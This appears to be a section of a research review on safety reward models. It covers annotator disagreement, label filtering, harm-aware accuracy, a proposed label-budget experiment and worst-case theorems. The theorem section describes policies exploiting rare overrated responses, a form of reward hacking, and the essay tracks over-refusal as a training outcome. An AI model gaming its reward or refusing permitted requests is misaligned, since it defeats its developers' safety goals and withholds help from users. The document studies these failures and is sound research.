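Ranking two responses takes many more comparisons when annotators are closely divided. In the earlier example, where 80% of annotators preferred one response, about 13 comparisons were enough to establish the order. If only 55% prefer it, reaching the same confidence takes about 400, and the developer learns only that people are almost evenly divided.

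The agreement rates for PKU-SafeRLHF and Safe RLHF are averages over all harm categories, so they don't show whether annotators agree about fraud but not about self-harm. *Jev-as-a-Reward* gives indirect reason to expect differences between categories, because its two reference judges disagreed about whether missed harm had risen significantly on health prompts.

Raw agreement is also misleading for rare harms. Suppose two annotators each mark 2% of responses as unsafe, choosing them at random. They agree about 96% of the time because they both mark nearly everything safe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

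$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa compares the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$. If annotators agree on 97% of responses and chance agreement is 96.1%, kappa is only about 0.23. A developer who compares categories by raw agreement could therefore conclude that the rarest harm has the clearest definition.

A dataset can also have plenty of labels that don't show whether each response is safe. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4o mini classify the responses in two public datasets as safe or unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, it marked 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe, because annotators had only said which response was safer. In the Anthropic HH data, it marked 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe, and Kumar and colleagues explain that many of these were rejected for being less helpful. They kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe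 rejected one, which left roughly one in eight of about 93,000 pairs.

Whether to discard pairs of unsafe responses depends on the training method. A Bradley–Terry reward model can learn from such a pair if one response is less harmful, so discarding it wastes a useful label. DPO can also learn the ranking, but it may make an unsafe response more likely.

The filter could itself create a shortage of safety labels. The instructions for GPT-4o mini covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. A response that reveals someone's home address might fit none of these, so the filter could treat it as safe and drop the pair. The judge agreed with human annotations on 93.0% of 200 responses, but those responses came from the trained policies, so this doesn't measure its accuracy on the original datasets.

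Repeated labelling could distinguish between these explanations. A developer could take 200 responses in each category and have five people label each one independently, without suggestions from a language model. A second group would then label the same responses using a more specific written rule.

- If the first group already agrees, but reward models trained on different samples of labels give different scores, the category needs more labels.
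- If only the second group agrees, it needs a better definition.
- If neither group agrees, more labels of the same kind will mostly measure the disagreement.

High agreement among annotators wouldn't prove that their rule is right, because they could all be following a bad instruction, such as one to reward any response that gives a US hotline number. Someone who understands the harm would still have to check the rule.

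### Whether a better test score means a safer policy

Much of the evidence for better data, per-category scoring and written rules is higher accuracy on RewardBench or similar tests. That accuracy is useful only if reward models that rank more test pairs correctly also produce safer policies. Methods that train the policy directly depend less on this assumption because researchers usually test the policy itself.

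Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why the connection can be weak. In the simplest version of their model, policy-gradient training changes the logit of a response $y$, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-V\big]$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward. A common response therefore has much more influence than a rare one.

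Suppose the policy answers a self-harm prompt with a curt refusal 30% of the time, with Response A 1% of the time, and with unsafe answers the rest of the time. The correct rewards are 0.8 for the refusal, 1 for Response A and −1 for the unsafe answers. The refusal's logit grows about 26 times as fast as Response A's, so the policy moves towards refusals. Once it refuses almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8 and improves very slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

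A reward model that wrongly gave the refusal −1 would lead the policy to Response A sooner. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error because it speeds up the increase in true reward. But the error could still be bad for safety. Until Response A became common, nothing would move the policy from unsafe answers towards refusals, so a developer who stopped training early would have a more dangerous policy.

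Other errors make little difference. If the reward model overrates Response B but still scores it below the policy's average, training usually makes B less likely anyway. Errors on responses that the policy almost never gives also have little effect at first. But the proof of this only covers responses whose initial probability is exponentially small in the length of training, so it applies to fewer responses in longer runs.

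#### A test that allows for harmless errors

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design *harm-aware accuracy*, where "harm" means harm to training and not to people. Ordinary accuracy counts a pair as correct if the preferred response A scores above the rejected response B. The new measure counts it as correct if

$$r(B)<\max\{r(A),\,\bar V\}$$

where $\bar V$ is an estimate of the policy's average reward. If A scores 0.2, B scores 0.5 and the average is 1, the pair counts as correct despite the wrong order. Training should make both responses less likely. That is fine if the policy has better answers available, but not if A is the best it can give.

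They tested the measure with four small language models and 13 reward models. For each combination, they ran training three times on general prompts and used another reward model in place of the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to probable responses didn't consistently help.

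With only 13 reward models, even these correlations are uncertain. A measured value of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. *Reward Auditor* found a much stronger relationship between unstable confidence and worse policies, but it used ten reward models chosen from the extremes. Neither experiment measured harm by category.

#### When low average error is not enough

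*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, which co-author Lukas summarised before its presentation at the ICML conference in 2025, examines the worst case. It measures a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. One of its results has these conditions:

- The reward model's average error on the training distribution is at most $\epsilon$, as a share of the reward's full range.
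- The policy is the best possible one for the learned reward.
- Some bad policy has a regret of at least $L$, and the responses it gives make up less than $\epsilon$ of the training distribution.

Under these conditions, there is a reward model with a low average error whose highest-scoring policy has a regret of at least $L$. The proof starts with the true reward and raises the scores of only the bad policy's responses. Those responses are so rare in the data that the average error stays below $\epsilon$, but the bad policy now gets the highest reward.

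Lukas gives the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model could overrate this style while its average error barely changed, and the policy could learn to use it. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, a hundred such policies with no responses in common are enough to make every training distribution unsafe in this sense, because they can't all have a large share of the data.

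A penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't remove the problem. A similar theorem holds with the penalty if the bad policy is the worst possible one and its responses are even rarer, below $\epsilon/(1+C)$, where the constant $C$ depends partly on the penalty.

The paper also proves that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the training distribution includes every possible response. But the largest error allowed is proportional to the probability of the rarest response. If that probability is one in a million and the developer wants regret below 10%, the average error must be below about 7 in 100 million.

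Regret is also an average. Suppose self-harm makes up 1% of prompts, and a policy gives the worst possible answer to those prompts and the best possible answer to all others. If rewards have the same range for every prompt, the policy's regret is only 1%. A developer who wants a guarantee for a rare harm has to define both error and regret within that category.

These theorems prove that a bad reward model can exist, but they don't show how likely training is to produce one. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. The theorems also apply to a policy that has fully exploited its reward, while Shang and colleagues follow training from a particular starting policy. A rare response may therefore matter little early in training but become the main problem later.

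Researchers could find out how useful test scores are for safety by repeating Shang and colleagues' experiment with safety prompts and more reward models. People would label the trained policies' responses, and the researchers would compare the harm in each category with the reward model's accuracy on that category. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.4 would be unlikely to arise by chance. A weak correlation would mean that a gain on RewardBench is a poor reason to choose a remedy.

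### Which remedy works best with the same labels

A fair comparison gives every remedy the same labels and then tests the resulting policies. SafeDPO and Safe RLHF used the same public dataset, but its labels were not scarce overall. OpenAI's comparison of written rules with 518 human safety ratings was closer to a test of label scarcity, but it covered only one small set of labels.

Kumar and colleagues compared five versions of DPO on the same pairs, with three training runs for each. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, averaged over three outside benchmarks.

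| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| Pairs in order from easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Gradually adding harder pairs | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Three stages, gradually adding harder pairs | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

The last method did best on all three models, but second place depended on the model. Results also varied between runs. For Qwen3-8B with ordinary DPO, the harmful response rate on one benchmark was 45.9%, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. A comparison with one run per method could easily have ranked some of them wrongly.

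The amount of data also mattered. With half the pairs, the best method still beat ordinary DPO trained on the full dataset for Llama, but did worse for Qwen. On a dataset about four times as large, half the pairs were enough for both models. A remedy that works well with thousands of labels may therefore lose its advantage with a few dozen. These tests also covered only one family of remedies.

#### An experiment that could decide it

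A broader experiment would include at least one remedy from each family:

| Remedy | Use of the labels |
|---|---|
| Shared reward model | Train on the labels from all categories |
| Targeted data | Train a shared model on the labels and on generated examples that fill gaps |
| Partial pooling | Combine a shared score with each category's own score |
| Written rules | Tune and check a judge model's instructions |
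| Ensemble | Train five reward models and subtract their standard deviation from the average score |
| Direct training | Train the policy with a separate margin for each category |

Each remedy would get 25, 100, 400 or 1,600 labels in each of six harm categories. A label should take the same amount of work for every remedy, for example one person judging one pair of responses and giving each response a safety label. Labels that a developer uses to choose settings or revise a rule should count towards the total. Otherwise, a method with many settings could use hundreds of extra labels for tuning and still appear to need only 25.

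Every combination would need about five runs, each with a new random seed and a fresh sample of labels. The label budget quadruples at each step, so random error from scarce labels should fall by about half each time. If the spread between runs hardly changes, the cause is probably something else, such as the randomness of training. A remedy that produces a small spread could still be a poor one, since every run could share the same error.

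The main result would be the share of harmful responses in the worst category after training. To avoid picking a category that looks worst by chance, researchers could use half the test prompts to identify it and the other half to measure it. They should also report over-refusal in that category.

The results would test the assumptions behind each remedy. If the judge can already identify the harm, written rules should do relatively well with 25 labels and improve slowly after that. Partial pooling should help most at 25 and 100 labels, then lose its advantage over separate models. Direct training should improve steadily if errors in the learned score were the main problem. A developer could use the points where the curves cross to decide when to change methods, though the simplest remedy would be the sensible choice if the curves stay close together.

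Grading would be the main expense. Testing six remedies at four budgets, with five runs each, would produce 120 policies, and giving each policy 400 test prompts per category would produce 288,000 responses. A judge model not used in training could grade most of them, while people checked a random sample from every remedy and category.
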